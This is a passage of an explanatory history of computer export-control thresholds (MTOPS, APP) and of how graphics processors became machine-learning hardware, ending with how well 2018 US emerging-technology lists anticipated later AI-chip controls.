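By 2006 the government had abandoned MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old measure made cheap, widely available processors look too much like specialised supercomputers. One reason was that MTOPS counted arithmetic on short numbers, which ordinary chips had become good at because it helps with sound and video. Counting it could inflate their rating for scientific work by up to a factor of two.

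The new measure was adjusted peak performance, or APP. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, had agreed to it in December 2005. The formula is

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

Here R is a processor's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, counting only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a row of numbers, and 0.3 for any other processor. The weights roughly reflect the share of peak speed that each type achieved on real applications. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), and exporting a computer above 0.75 WT to a tier 3 country required a licence.

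The bureau's guide calculates the APP of two computers with the same processor, a 2.6 GHz AMD Opteron that performs two operations per clock cycle. The processor's peak speed is 2.6 billion × 2 = 5.2 billion operations a second, or 0.0052 trillion. Because it isn't a vector processor, this figure is multiplied by 0.3, which gives an APP of 0.00156 WT.

The Cray XT3 connects its Opterons with a specially designed network, so the exporter adds up the performance of all of them. With 4,096 processors the machine reaches 6.39 WT, more than eight times the limit, and even 481 processors would exceed it. The other computer is a cluster of four-processor servers on ordinary Ethernet. For standard networks like this, the exporter counts only the fastest single server, which reaches 0.00624 WT. A cluster of 1,024 servers also has 4,096 processors, but it gets the same rating as one server, less than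 1% of the limit.

Officials did this on purpose. Chinese clusters of ordinary parts were already on the Top500 list of the world's fastest computers, so a rule that added up their processors would have been impossible to enforce. The government now concentrated on machines with vector processors or special networks, which clusters could not easily replace. This aim was more realistic, but it meant no longer trying to limit a country's total computing power.

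The choice of 0.75 WT is harder to defend. GAO could not determine why officials chose that level over the others they considered, according to its *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). Commerce had licensed 29 computers since the 2002 increase, with extensive conditions, and 28 of them would no longer need a licence. Commerce and Defense replied that they had compared a large amount of data from government, industry and intelligence sources. According to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, the Wassenaar countries agreed to raise the limit in December 2009.

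The 2006 rule contained another Itanium forecast. Technology for designing computers had its own limit of 0.04 WT, which the Wassenaar countries based on chip makers' projections for the end of 2007. The bureau's example was a 4 GHz Itanium with two processors on one chip, at 0.0384 WT. No Itanium ever ran at 4 GHz, and the fastest at the end of 2007 ran at about 1.7 GHz. The bureau's guide gives four operations per tick for the Itanium 2, which puts that chip at about 0.004 WT, roughly a tenth of the forecast.

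Under the new measure, a processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero, however fast it is. This rule attracted little attention at the time, but it was the measure's most important feature for AI. Neural networks work well with 16-bit or even shorter numbers, and an accelerator built only for those would have an APP of zero. The formula also excluded processors that only ran a video display. Graphics accelerators were on a separate list with much looser controls, but the bureau measured them by how fast they could draw lines.

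The technical committee behind the guide did foresee another kind of accelerator. As a thought experiment, it described a future server with an ordinary processor and an attached chip containing 64 arithmetic units. It got the general design right, but still assumed that the important arithmetic would be 64-bit.

### The Power Mac G4

Some consumer products crossed, or seemed to cross, the old limits. Apple launched the Power Mac G4 desktop computer at the end of August 1999. Its processor could perform the same operation on several short numbers at once, which pushed its rating above 2,000 MTOPS. Apple then ran a television advertisement in which tanks surrounded the computer and a narrator said that the US government had classified it as a weapon.

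Apple's computer was subject to a real export restriction, but calling it a weapon was advertising. It had exceeded a general speed limit for civilian goods, which applied whether or not anyone had found a military use for it. Sales to tier 3 countries now required advance notice, and military buyers there needed a licence, but customers in Western Europe and Japan could buy one freely. The Clinton administration had also announced in July, before the launch, that it would raise both limits to 6,500. The notification limit could not change for six months, so Apple's claim held only for a short time.

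Under the 2006 measure, a 450 MHz Power Mac would have rated about 0.0003 WT, or 1/2,800 of the limit, even assuming two 64-bit operations per clock cycle.

### The PlayStation 2

Sony started selling the PlayStation 2 in Japan in March 2000, and a Trade Ministry official confirmed that the ministry had imposed export controls on it that month, according to Widescreen Review, a home cinema magazine. The ministry classed the console and its memory card as general-purpose products related to conventional weapons because they contained parts that might be useful in devices such as missile guidance systems.

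The Los Angeles Times' *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License* reports, mostly from Japanese newspapers, that anyone exporting more than $472 worth of restricted goods from Japan needed a licence. A PlayStation 2 cost $376, so a traveller could take out one without a licence, but not two. Violators faced up to five years in prison. The newspaper Asahi compared the console's fast image processing to that of a missile guidance system, which typically sends pictures from a camera on the missile to an operator who steers it. Sony confirmed the restriction but would not comment on military uses.

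None of these reports identified a missile that used PlayStation parts. Sony called the controls little more than extra paperwork, and by mid-April the ministry had simplified the procedure. The trade minister, Takashi Fukaya, explained that the console was a general-purpose product, according to Widescreen Review's *Japan Eases Export Limits On Sony PlayStation2* (2000). CDRinfo's *Japan to Ease Sony Playstation2 Export Controls* (2000) reported that analysts had not expected the controls to affect Sony's planned exports.

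The story about Iraq has much weaker support. On 19 December 2000 Farah (2000) wrote on the news site WorldNetDaily that buyers had shipped as many as 4,000 of the consoles from the United States to Iraq, citing unnamed military intelligence sources and a secret Defense Intelligence Agency report. The fear was that Iraq would link the consoles into a supercomputer. Within about a week Huffman (2000), writing for the news agency UPI, had found defence and video game experts who rejected the idea. According to The Japan Times' *The dangers that lie ahead* (2001), Sony officials doubted that anyone could have bought so many at a time when hundreds of thousands of players were still waiting for one.

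The Japan Times also cited experts who said that PlayStations could not work in parallel. This was an overstatement, because researchers at the University of Illinois linked about 70 of them in 2003, though they needed a Linux kit that Sony had not yet released in 2000. None of these accounts includes public evidence that consoles were shipped to Iraq or that Iraq built a cluster.

The rumour still circulates. The military news site We Are The Mighty presents it as fact and adds that Saddam Hussein's purchases forced the US government to impose export restrictions. Japan imposed the documented restriction on the console, nine months before the rumour appeared. American rules already banned almost all exports of high-performance computers to Iraq. The console's main processor could not do 64-bit arithmetic, so its APP would have been zero under the 2006 formula.

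### The PlayStation 3 and Roadrunner

In 2010 the US Air Force Research Laboratory linked 1,760 PlayStation 3 consoles into a computer called the Condor Cluster. We Are The Mighty describes it as the world's 33rd fastest computer and the fastest in the Defense Department. That ranking is too high, because the laboratory's figure of about 500 trillion operations a second counted 32-bit arithmetic, while the Top500 list uses a 64-bit test. 32-bit arithmetic was good enough for the laboratory's purposes, such as processing radar images and surveillance video.

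The consoles were useful because of their processor, the Cell, which Sony had developed with IBM and Toshiba. It combined one general-purpose core with eight small ones designed for repetitive arithmetic, six of which were available to programs on the PlayStation 3. Each small core had only 256 kilobytes of memory, so the programmer had to copy data in, run the calculation and copy the results out. Writing such programs was laborious, but they ran fast when written well. Sony sold early consoles at a loss, expecting to earn the money back on games, so buyers who wanted only the processor got it cheaply.

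Roadrunner, which IBM built for Los Alamos, used nearly 13,000 Cell chips alongside ordinary AMD processors. In 2008 it became the first computer to sustain more than a thousand trillion 64-bit operations a second on the Top500 test, and the laboratory used it to simulate nuclear weapons. IBM had redesigned the PlayStation's Cell chip for Roadrunner, making it several times faster at 64-bit arithmetic and able to use far more memory. Games needed neither change, so nobody could have built Roadrunner by buying consoles, though people often describe it as a supercomputer made from PlayStation chips.

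The Air Force connected its consoles with ordinary Ethernet, so under the export rules an exporter would have counted only the fastest single computer in the cluster. The main network in Roadrunner, the world's fastest computer in 2008, was InfiniBand, which the bureau's guide also treats as a standard network. Roadrunner would therefore have had the rating of one of its nodes, unless officials decided that another part of its design required them to add the nodes together.

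Consoles had little future as parts for computing clusters, partly because Sony controlled what they could run. Clusters depended on the option to install another operating system, which Sony removed in a software update in April 2010. Owners could keep the old software, but they could no longer count on replacements for broken consoles. Each PlayStation 3 also had only 256 megabytes of main memory and a slow network connection, and nobody could upgrade either.

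IBM stopped developing a successor to the Cell for supercomputers in 2009. GPUs were becoming easier to program, and they sold in a much larger market, which paid for new versions. The Condor Cluster already contained 168 GPUs. Los Alamos shut Roadrunner down in 2013, when a newer machine of the same speed used about half as much electricity. Sony's next console, released that year, had an AMD chip that combined a conventional CPU with a GPU.

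## How graphics processors became machine-learning hardware, 2001–2017

By the time IBM stopped developing the Cell in 2009, researchers had been running neural networks on graphics cards for at least five years. The cards' makers were competing to make games look better. They later adapted their chips for scientific computing too, and from 2016 for neural networks in particular.

### From built-in effects to programs

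Early GPUs were "configurable but not programmable", a phrase that *Close to the metal* (Rella, 2023) takes from computer scientists. A game could switch the chip's built-in effects on and off but could not give it new instructions. This changed in 2001 with NVIDIA's GeForce 3, which accepted short programs called shaders. A vertex shader moves the corners of the triangles that make up a three-dimensional scene, and a pixel shader works out the colour of each pixel inside a triangle. Game designers wanted shaders to make water, skin and shadows look more realistic.

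*Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, 2005) explains why pixel shaders were useful for work other than graphics. The GPU ran the same shader once for every pixel, and each run could change only its own pixel. No pixel depended on another's result, so the chip could calculate them in any order and as many at a time as it had circuits for. Each circuit also handled four numbers at once, because a colour has four components (red, green, blue and transparency).

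The first pixel shaders were too imprecise for most scientific work. In 2002 ATI, NVIDIA's main rival, released the Radeon 9700 Pro, whose pixel shaders used 24-bit floating-point numbers, which can represent both very large and very small values.

### A neural network drawn as a picture

Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, used that card to find text in photographs. The chip could only draw, so they had to express the network as a drawing. They stored the weights of a layer as one texture (an image that a game would normally wrap around an object) and the inputs as another, then had the card draw a rectangle. For the pixel in row i and column j, the shader read row i of the weights and column j of the inputs, multiplied them pair by pair, added up the products and stored the sum as the pixel's colour. A second pass over the picture added a constant to each sum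 and mapped the result into the range from 0 to 1. The picture then became the input texture for the next layer.

Their network processed the photograph through a window of 11 × 11 pixels, and its hidden layer had 30 units. If each unit takes all 121 pixels as input, one window requires 30 × 121 = 3,630 multiplications and as many additions. The card's largest texture was 2,048 pixels wide, so it could process 2,048 windows together. The output is an image of 30 × 2,048 = 61,440 pixels, each requiring 121 multiplications and as many additions. The layer therefore requires about 7.4 million of each, in 61,440 sums that do not depend on one another. This is much the same work as shading a small image in a game with an unusually long shader.

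Oh and Jung reported a 20-fold speed-up over a CPU, although they did not say which CPU. Creating the textures took 88% of the GPU's time, and the arithmetic took most of the rest. For the arithmetic alone, the GPU was about 190 times as fast as the CPU program. Oh and Jung only ran a network they had already trained, so the experiment didn't show whether a GPU could do the training.

### Training on GPUs, 2005–2006

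Steinkraus and his co-authors, two of them at Microsoft, trained a network on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. Training required about twenty different shaders. Adding up a long row of numbers was awkward because pixels could not share results, so the program drew one picture of partial sums after another until a single total remained.

The speed-up was small. With 1,000 hidden units, an NVIDIA card trained the network 3.3 times as fast as the team's basic CPU program, but only 1.5 times as fast as the same CPU running Intel's tuned mathematics library. With 200 units, the CPU running Intel's library was faster than the card. An ATI card was seven times as fast as the basic program, but its 24-bit arithmetic was too imprecise for training, and the finished network made about twice as many errors.

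Steinkraus and colleagues made a mainly economic case for GPUs. One of the three had seen or taken part in several attempts to build special machine-learning hardware, and they wrote that such projects usually end "in disaster" because the hardware is expensive, badly documented and obsolete within a few years, and nobody else has the hardware needed to run the software. A high-end graphics card cost $200 to $500. Its successor would run the same program faster, and the latest generation had doubled the speed.

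In 2006 Kumar Chellapilla, Sidd Puri and Patrice Simard extended the approach to convolutional networks in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*. These networks slide a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image. The researchers copied each patch of the image into a column of a large matrix, which turned the operation into one matrix multiplication. This meant that convolutional networks could run well on any hardware that was good at multiplying matrices.

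The largest speed-ups of the period came from Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory. In September 2005, Bremer, Johnson and colleagues presented the laboratory's work on using GPUs for intelligence analysis in *Application Kernels on Graphics Processing Units*. Their GPU performed convolution, here as a general image-processing step, 194 times as fast as a Pentium 4. It was 24 times as fast on support vector machines, then the most popular method for teaching a computer to sort things into categories. Steinkraus and colleagues also had GPUs working, but that same year they wrongly ruled out support vector machines on the grounds that they needed too much memory access. *Fast Support Vector Machine Training and Classification on Graphics Processors* (Catanzaro, 2008) reported training speed-ups of 9 to 35 times.

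### Unified processors and CUDA

Until 2006, NVIDIA's GPUs had separate circuits for processing vertices and pixels, so the vertex circuits stood idle when a scene had few triangles and many pixels. NVIDIA's Tesla design of 2006 replaced both with a single pool of identical cores that could do either job, as Del Sozzo and colleagues describe. The change made sense for games, and it also turned the GPU into a large set of fairly general arithmetic units.

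Programmers still needed a way to use those units without expressing their calculations as drawing operations. NVIDIA provided one in 2007 with the first version of CUDA, a programming system based on the language C. Ian Buck, who co-wrote the 2005 paper on the digit experiment, had joined NVIDIA by then and led the work. ATI had launched a competing system, Close to Metal, in 2006. AMD, which bought ATI, later dropped Close to Metal in favour of an open standard.

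CUDA also let neighbouring calculations share data, which pixel shaders did not. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) describes the GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 cores in 30 groups of eight. Each group had 16 kilobytes of fast memory that all its threads (the small parallel strands of a program) could read and write.

Shared memory greatly reduces memory traffic in matrix multiplication. If 256 threads work on a 16 × 16 square of outputs, they can copy a 16 × 16 square from each input matrix into shared memory, where 16 threads use each number. The card then fetches a number from its main memory once for every 16 multiplications, while a simpler program would fetch it for every multiplication. The arithmetic is the same, but the program spends far less time waiting for memory.

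### From 13 times faster to 73

Raina and his co-authors at Stanford wanted to train networks with 100 million weights when most published ones had fewer than four million. Their GPU, a GTX 280, trained small networks 12.9 times as fast as a dual-core CPU. It trained the largest network, which had 45 million weights, 72.6 times as fast. A pass through a million examples took 29 minutes on the GPU and almost 35 hours on the CPU.

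Much of the rise from 13 to 73 came from the CPU becoming less efficient on larger networks. From the second-smallest network to the largest, the number of weights grew by a factor of almost 11. The GPU's running time grew roughly in proportion, by a factor of 9.4, but the CPU's grew by a factor of 42. If the CPU had kept its earlier efficiency, the GPU would have been about 19 times as fast. This roughly matches the specifications, which put the GTX 280's peak arithmetic speed at 12 to 18 times that of the two CPU cores, depending on how one counts the GPU's operations. The 73-fold speedup was still real for anyone who needed a large network in 2009, but it partly reflects the faults of a particular CPU and its software.

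In April 2009 Alex Krizhevsky, a student at the University of Toronto, wrote up a convolutional network he had programmed in CUDA. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA* (Krizhevsky, 2009) reported that the convolutions ran 125 to 150 times as fast as on a CPU. The network trained in about 20 minutes and sorted small colour photographs into ten categories with 58% accuracy. His best result with other methods was about 65%, so the GPU's speed had not yet improved accuracy.

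In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), a Swiss team, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, trained a larger version of the plainest kind of neural network with the standard method, which was already decades old. The best network misread 35 of 10,000 MNIST digits, an error rate of 0.35% against the previous record of 0.39%. Training it took 114.5 hours on one GTX 280 graphics card. The main calculations ran 40 times as fast as on the CPU, which would have needed about six months. The team concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms.

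| Year | Experiment | GPU | Compared with | Task | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Oh and Jung | Radeon 9700 Pro | Unnamed CPU | Running a network | About 20 |
| 2005 | Steinkraus and colleagues | GeForce 6800 Ultra | 3 GHz Pentium 4 | Training | Up to 3.3 |
| 2005 | Bremer and colleagues | GeForce 7800 | 2.4 GHz Pentium 4 | Convolution of images | 194 |
| 2009 | Raina and colleagues | GeForce GTX 280 | 3.16 GHz dual-core CPU | Training | 12.9 to 72.6 |
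| 2009 | Krizhevsky | NVIDIA card | 2.4 GHz Core 2 Duo | Convolution in a network | 125 to 150 |
| 2010 | Cireşan and colleagues | GeForce GTX 280 | 2.66 GHz Core 2 Quad | Training | 40 |

Comparing these figures from year to year is a poor way to judge how fast GPUs improved, because some cover a single operation and others a whole training run, and the CPU programs differ in quality.

### AlexNet

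In 2012 Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a much larger convolutional network, AlexNet, in the ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs. They trained it on two GeForce GTX 580 gaming cards, which cost about $500 each. The correct answer was missing from AlexNet's top five predictions for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

The amount of computation is easy to estimate. Running AlexNet on one image takes about 1.43 billion operations, and training takes roughly three times as many, because the program also has to work out how to adjust each weight. The training set had 1.2 million images, and the network went through it 90 times:

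3 × 1.43 billion × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁷ operations

Training took five to six days, so the two cards together averaged about a trillion operations a second, roughly 30% of their combined peak. Memory was the main limit on the network's size. Each card had 3 gigabytes, so the team split the network across two.

Also in 2012, Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. Adam Coates and colleagues, including Catanzaro and Ng, matched the result with GPUs the next year in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*. They call using faster chips "scaling up" and adding more machines "scaling out". Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, says that their system took two CPU cores and four GPUs, while NVIDIA's *Accelerating AI with GPUs* gives the comparison as 12 GPUs against 2,000 CPUs. The figure of 12 GPUs is better, because Coates's team used three servers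 with four GPUs each. A university department could still afford that equipment, while very few organisations could have afforded Google's.

### Circuits for neural networks

Until 2016, neural networks used the arithmetic that graphics processors provided for games, mostly on 32-bit numbers. That year, NVIDIA's Pascal design added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic, which programs had previously had to imitate in software. A 16-bit number takes half the memory of a 32-bit one, and the circuits that process it are smaller and faster.

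Yet in 2005 even 24 bits had been too few for training. Training makes small corrections to each weight, which low-precision arithmetic can round away. Near 1, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.001 apart. If a program adds 0.0001 to a weight of 1, the result rounds back to 1, and after 10,000 such corrections the weight is still 1 when it should be 2. Researchers avoided this by multiplying in 16 bits but keeping the running totals and a master copy of the weights in 32 bits.

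The Tensor Cores that NVIDIA introduced with its Volta design in 2017 fit this method. Each one multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and can add the result to a matrix of 32-bit numbers. The product has 16 entries, and each entry takes four multiply-and-add steps, which gives the 64 steps per clock tick. The V100, the first GPU to have them, contained 640 Tensor Cores and ran at about 1.53 billion ticks a second. Counting each step as two operations, its peak was

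640 × 64 × 2 × 1.53 billion ≈ 125 trillion operations a second.

The chip's ordinary cores could perform about 15.7 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, an eighth as many as its Tensor Cores, which could do little except multiply matrices. The chip owed most of its speed for AI to these Tensor Cores. By then NVIDIA was designing for neural networks on purpose, so its AI hardware was no longer a spillover from graphics. Some AI technology even spilled over into graphics. In 2018 NVIDIA put Tensor Cores into gaming cards, where a neural network now sharpens the picture.

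### When could an informed observer have known?

Microsoft had the idea of running machine learning on graphics processors before its patent application became public. *System and method for accelerating and optimizing the processing of machine learning*, by Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, claims a priority date of 9 December 2003, but according to the later patent, the European application became public on 31 August 2005. Oh and Jung's paper came out between those dates, but it described one small network and an unnamed CPU.

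September 2005 is the earliest well-supported date for forecasting that GPUs would become significant. By then an observer could read about training on a GPU, look up the patent application and hear Livermore's results at a conference on military and other embedded computing. Bremer and colleagues also gave reasons to expect more progress: GPUs were becoming programmable, they were improving faster than CPUs, and a mass market was paying for them. The Livermore team forecast speeds of 400 billion operations a second in 2006 and one trillion in 2007. The first single graphics chip to reach a trillion, in AMD's Radeon HD 4850, went on sale in June 2008, so the forecast was about a year early, which is a good result for an exponential trend.

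In 2006, BIS adopted a measure for its computer export rules that counted only 64-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA's GPUs had no hardware for that until 2008, so until then they rated zero. The Livermore talk had already shown that a program could get almost the same precision by using pairs of 32-bit numbers, with a slowdown of only 1.3 to 1.4 times in the team's tests. The zero rating was therefore misleading even for the scientific work that the measure was meant to cover.

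Nobody in 2005 could have seen that neural networks would matter so much. Livermore's list of highlights does not include any. According to The Irish Times' *Nvidia played its way to the domination of AI*, it was clear soon after 1999 that GPUs would have uses outside graphics, but not what those uses would be. NVIDIA itself put more effort into mobile computing and large visual simulations. Someone who predicted in 2005 that GPUs would become important for pattern recognition and intelligence work would have had good evidence, but could have made an equally good case for the Cell.

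By mid-2009 there was direct evidence for neural networks, with two independent groups reporting speed-ups of 70 times or more. AlexNet removed most of the remaining doubt in 2012. According to The Irish Times, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also saw AI's potential that year. The first American controls on AI chips came in 2022, so an official who had started a watch list in 2005 would have had 17 years before then.

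### Luck

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example of an idea that lost for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but CPUs fetched data through a single narrow channel and were badly suited to matrix multiplication. Graphics processors, which the games industry had paid for, were better suited to it, and Hooker calls this a "hardware fluke".

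Hooker lists several earlier machines that failed to fill the gap. She describes most of them as designs for logic programming, then the dominant approach to AI. She includes the Ring Array Processor of 1989 in that group, although its designers in Berkeley built it for neural networks. This correction supports her larger argument that suitable hardware existed but failed because, without a consumer market, nobody could afford to keep improving it. By her figures, a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop.

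She admits that the theory is hard to test, since nobody can rerun history with different chips. Her best evidence is capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision that seems to be losing now. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the concern to language models, arguing that hardware built for the dominant design speeds up research on that design and holds back the alternatives.

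Researchers came to use GPUs only partly by luck. In the 1980s Hinton and others had argued that neural networks needed massive parallelism, and Steinkraus and colleagues chose graphics cards after comparing them with the alternatives. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) makes a related point, that researchers can influence hardware as well as adapt to it, for example by writing software for designs that are not yet common. The chips of 2016 and 2017 support this. Researchers were lucky that games had a large market and needed similar arithmetic.

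### Strategy

People at NVIDIA describe this history as planned. Catanzaro, now its vice-president of applied deep learning research, said that the company wants AI researchers "to be limited only by their own thoughts". NVIDIA's *Pushing Forward the Frontiers of Natural Language Processing* reports this under a heading that calls CUDA a tool for dreamers. On this view, the company planned to make a general tool, give it to as many people as possible and let them find uses for it. Catanzaro's own career fits this account. He told the events company RE-WORK in 2017 that as a graduate student he was looking for uses for parallel computing and picked machine learning, although neural networks were out of favour at the time.

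Putting CUDA on gaming cards cost Nvidia money long before it made any. Huang has called the decision a bet that could have lost him the company, as Zuhair reports in *NVIDIA CEO Reveals How The Company Survived an "Existential Threat"*. Huang has good reason to remember a successful gamble as brave. Lattner (2025), *How did CUDA succeed?*, is stronger evidence because Chris Lattner's company sells a competing product. He credits CUDA's success to execution, long investment, customers' dependence on the software and "a little bit of luck".

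This explains a lot about why NVIDIA did better than ATI. It explains less about AI, because NVIDIA was preparing for some large use of parallel computing without knowing which. It reacted quickly in 2012 because researchers already had its tools.

### Shared mathematics

Graphics and AI use similar arithmetic. To rotate an object, a game multiplies the position of each corner by a 4 × 4 matrix, which takes 16 multiplications and 12 additions, and repeats this for every corner in the scene. A neural network does the same kind of calculation with longer rows of numbers. Catanzaro also told The Irish Times that graphics and AI both give better results with more computing power, but this is a looser resemblance because it is true of many things, including weather forecasting.

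Graphics and neural-network workloads are only partly alike. A pixel can be shaded without data from its neighbours, but a network has to sum long rows of numbers and reuse each weight many times, which the GPU programs of 2005 handled poorly. Later chips dealt with this by adding shared memory. The similarity in mathematics also doesn't explain when GPUs became machine-learning hardware, or why the Cell processor, which was good at the same arithmetic, disappeared.

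For a forecaster, though, this is the most useful of the three explanations, because anyone in 2004 could have compared a neural network's equations with a graphics chip's instructions. Nobody can plan around luck, and a company's strategy is visible mainly in hindsight.

### The chips that mine Bitcoin

Bitcoin miners also used GPUs but later moved to other hardware. A miner takes a block of transactions, adds a number and runs the result twice through SHA-256, a function that scrambles it into a string of 256 bits. The miner keeps changing the number and trying again until the string is below a certain value, which earns the miner new coins. The attempts are independent, so GPUs were much faster at this than CPUs, and by 2011 many miners used them.

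SHA-256 consists of additions, bit shifts and simple logical operations on 32-bit numbers, with no multiplication. From 2013 manufacturers sold chips that computed only SHA-256, with the steps of the function fixed in the wiring. These chips cannot process matrices because they cannot be reprogrammed and have no multipliers and hardly any memory.

The Antminer S9, a 2016 Bitcoin-mining machine with 189 mining chips, made about 13.5 trillion mining attempts a second. Each attempt takes around 4,000 simple steps, so the machine performed over 50,000 trillion steps a second, more than 50 times an H100's peak rate. An export threshold that counted every kind of operation equally would rank this machine, which is useless for AI, far above any AI chip.

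Miners of other currencies, especially Ethereum, kept buying GPUs until 2022. Rella argues that their demand, added to that from games, paid for faster and more efficient chips and so helped machine learning. Mining may have helped later on, but it was a minor part of the GPU market when AlexNet appeared, and Tensor Cores are not useful for mining. Owners of used Ethereum cards could train neural networks on them, but Bitcoin miners who moved into AI had to buy new chips and could reuse only their buildings and power connections.

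### The conditions for spillover

Four conditions distinguish the hardware that was adopted for machine learning from the hardware that wasn't. First, the chip must suit the arithmetic, which for neural networks means doing many multiplications and additions at once, with enough memory bandwidth to supply the data. Second, outsiders must be able to program it. Third, another market must already pay for mass production, so that the chip is cheap and a better version comes out every year or two. Fourth, programmers need a usable language and libraries of ready-made routines. Krizhevsky's 2009 program, for example, used an NVIDIA library for its ordinary matrix multiplications.

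| Hardware | Suitable arithmetic | Programmable | Mass-produced | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-network machines, around 1990 | Yes | Partly | No | Little |
| Bitcoin-mining chips, from 2013 | No | No | Yes | None |
| GPUs in 2005 | Yes | With difficulty | Yes | Little |
| Cell processor in 2006 | Yes | With difficulty | Yes | Little |
| GPUs from 2007 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

GPUs met all four conditions by the end of 2007, almost five years before AlexNet. The list would have helped rule out candidates, but it would not have identified a winner early, since GPUs in 2005 and the Cell in 2006 score the same on it. The two later diverged because GPUs had a larger market.

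## Naming important hardware in advance, 2018–2022

By 2018 GPUs were the standard hardware for training neural networks, and American companies could still sell their best ones to most civilian buyers in China without a licence. That August, Congress told the government to keep looking for important new technologies before they caused trouble. Over the next few years officials, consultants and researchers wrote down their expectations about AI chips, and most of these can now be checked.

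### The 2018 law

Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act, codified as *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, requires the president to run a "regular, ongoing interagency process" to identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It excludes technologies that the government already treats as critical, mostly because they are on a control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the technologies that qualify "1758 technologies" on its *Emerging Technologies* page.

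Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, a law firm's guide, describes a 2012 procedure that let BIS control any unlisted item that gave the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, as long as the government tried to get its allies to adopt the control within three years. Congress made that option a requirement in 2018, while reforming the screening of foreign investment.

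The law requires officials to consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how a control would affect American development of it, and whether a control would stop it from spreading. The last two require predicting the control's effects, so this takes more foresight than listing promising inventions. An advisory committee must also identify technologies likely to develop in five or ten years, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises American laws. Once officials have identified a technology, they must at least require a licence for exports to countries under an American embargo. This includes China, which is under an arms embargo.

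### The candidates of November 2018

On 19 November 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its first candidates for export control in *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*. The notice lists 46 examples in 14 categories, from synthetic biology to "smart dust". Six of the examples concern computing hardware or access to it. BIS gave no speeds, sizes or other limits, and it was asking for comments, not announcing controls. The notice is therefore a weak forecast, but it records which types of hardware officials thought might matter.

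| Entry in 2018 | Later US control | Importance by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chipsets | The most powerful ones, from October 2022 | Nearly all advanced AI depends on them |
| AI cloud technologies | Some remote access, from November 2026 | Many AI companies rent their computing |
| Stacked memory on chip | High-bandwidth memory (HBM), from December 2024 | Leading AI accelerators need it |
| Quantum computing | Quantum computers above set limits, from September 2024 | Little practical use so far |
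| Systems-on-chip | None for the class as a whole | In every smartphone; too broad to judge |
| Memory-centric logic | None for the class as a whole | Rare in AI data centres |

BIS later controlled at least part of four of the six entries, but this is less impressive given how broad they were. "AI chipsets", for example, covers everything from a small circuit in a phone to a data-centre GPU. The hard part was deciding which of those chips needed a licence, and that took BIS almost four more years. The equivalent decision for cloud computing took exactly eight years.

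The memory entry, "stacked memory on chip", came close to describing HBM. The phrase suggests memory on top of the processor, whereas HBM usually sits beside the processor in the same package. NVIDIA had used HBM in its data-centre GPUs since 2016, so an official who knew those products could have named it. Memory-centric logic was aimed at a real bottleneck, the movement of data, and does some of the arithmetic inside or next to the memory to avoid it, but few AI companies have adopted it.

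The BIS notice had no entry for neuromorphic chips, which imitate nerve cells by sending short pulses and staying mostly idle between them. IBM and Intel had both built well-known examples by 2017. The nearest wording was "brain modelling", given as an example of what neural networks are used for, though the term "AI chipsets" was broad enough to cover neuromorphic chips. These chips have remained mainly research devices, so the omission has not mattered so far.

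Leaving out the equipment and software for making chips was more serious, because these became subject to some of the most important American controls. The omission was partly excusable, because BIS had limited the notice to technologies that the control list did not already describe, and the list did describe some chip-making equipment. BIS had also promised a separate notice on foundational technologies. But in August 2022, it used the 2018 law to control software for designing chips with a new type of transistor, and that software had not been among the 46 examples.

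### Specialised chips against GPUs

In 2018 the main disagreement about AI hardware was whether more specialised chips would replace GPUs. The two candidates were field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) and application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs). An FPGA has circuits that the buyer can reconfigure. An ASIC, such as Google's TPU, has circuits fixed for one kind of work. Both can be faster than a GPU and use less power, but they are less flexible, and an ASIC is worth designing only if someone needs a great many.

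Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, thought it unclear whether any rival chip would displace the GPU. The evidence was poor because most of it came from manufacturers. Google reported that its TPU ran trained models 15 to 30 times as fast as GPUs and CPUs of the time, and NVIDIA replied that Google had not compared the TPU with NVIDIA's latest chips. Graphcore, a British start-up, claimed that eight of its cards matched 128 GPUs. The industry had no common test to settle such disputes.

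Hwang was more definite about where the computing would happen. He expected many users to keep training on GPUs in the near term, and training to remain in a small number of data centres. He expected specialised chips, which were faster and used less power, to move inference onto phones, cars and other devices. He was right about training. Inference has spread to devices, and most new phones have an AI accelerator, but the large language models that arrived a few years later run mostly in data centres.

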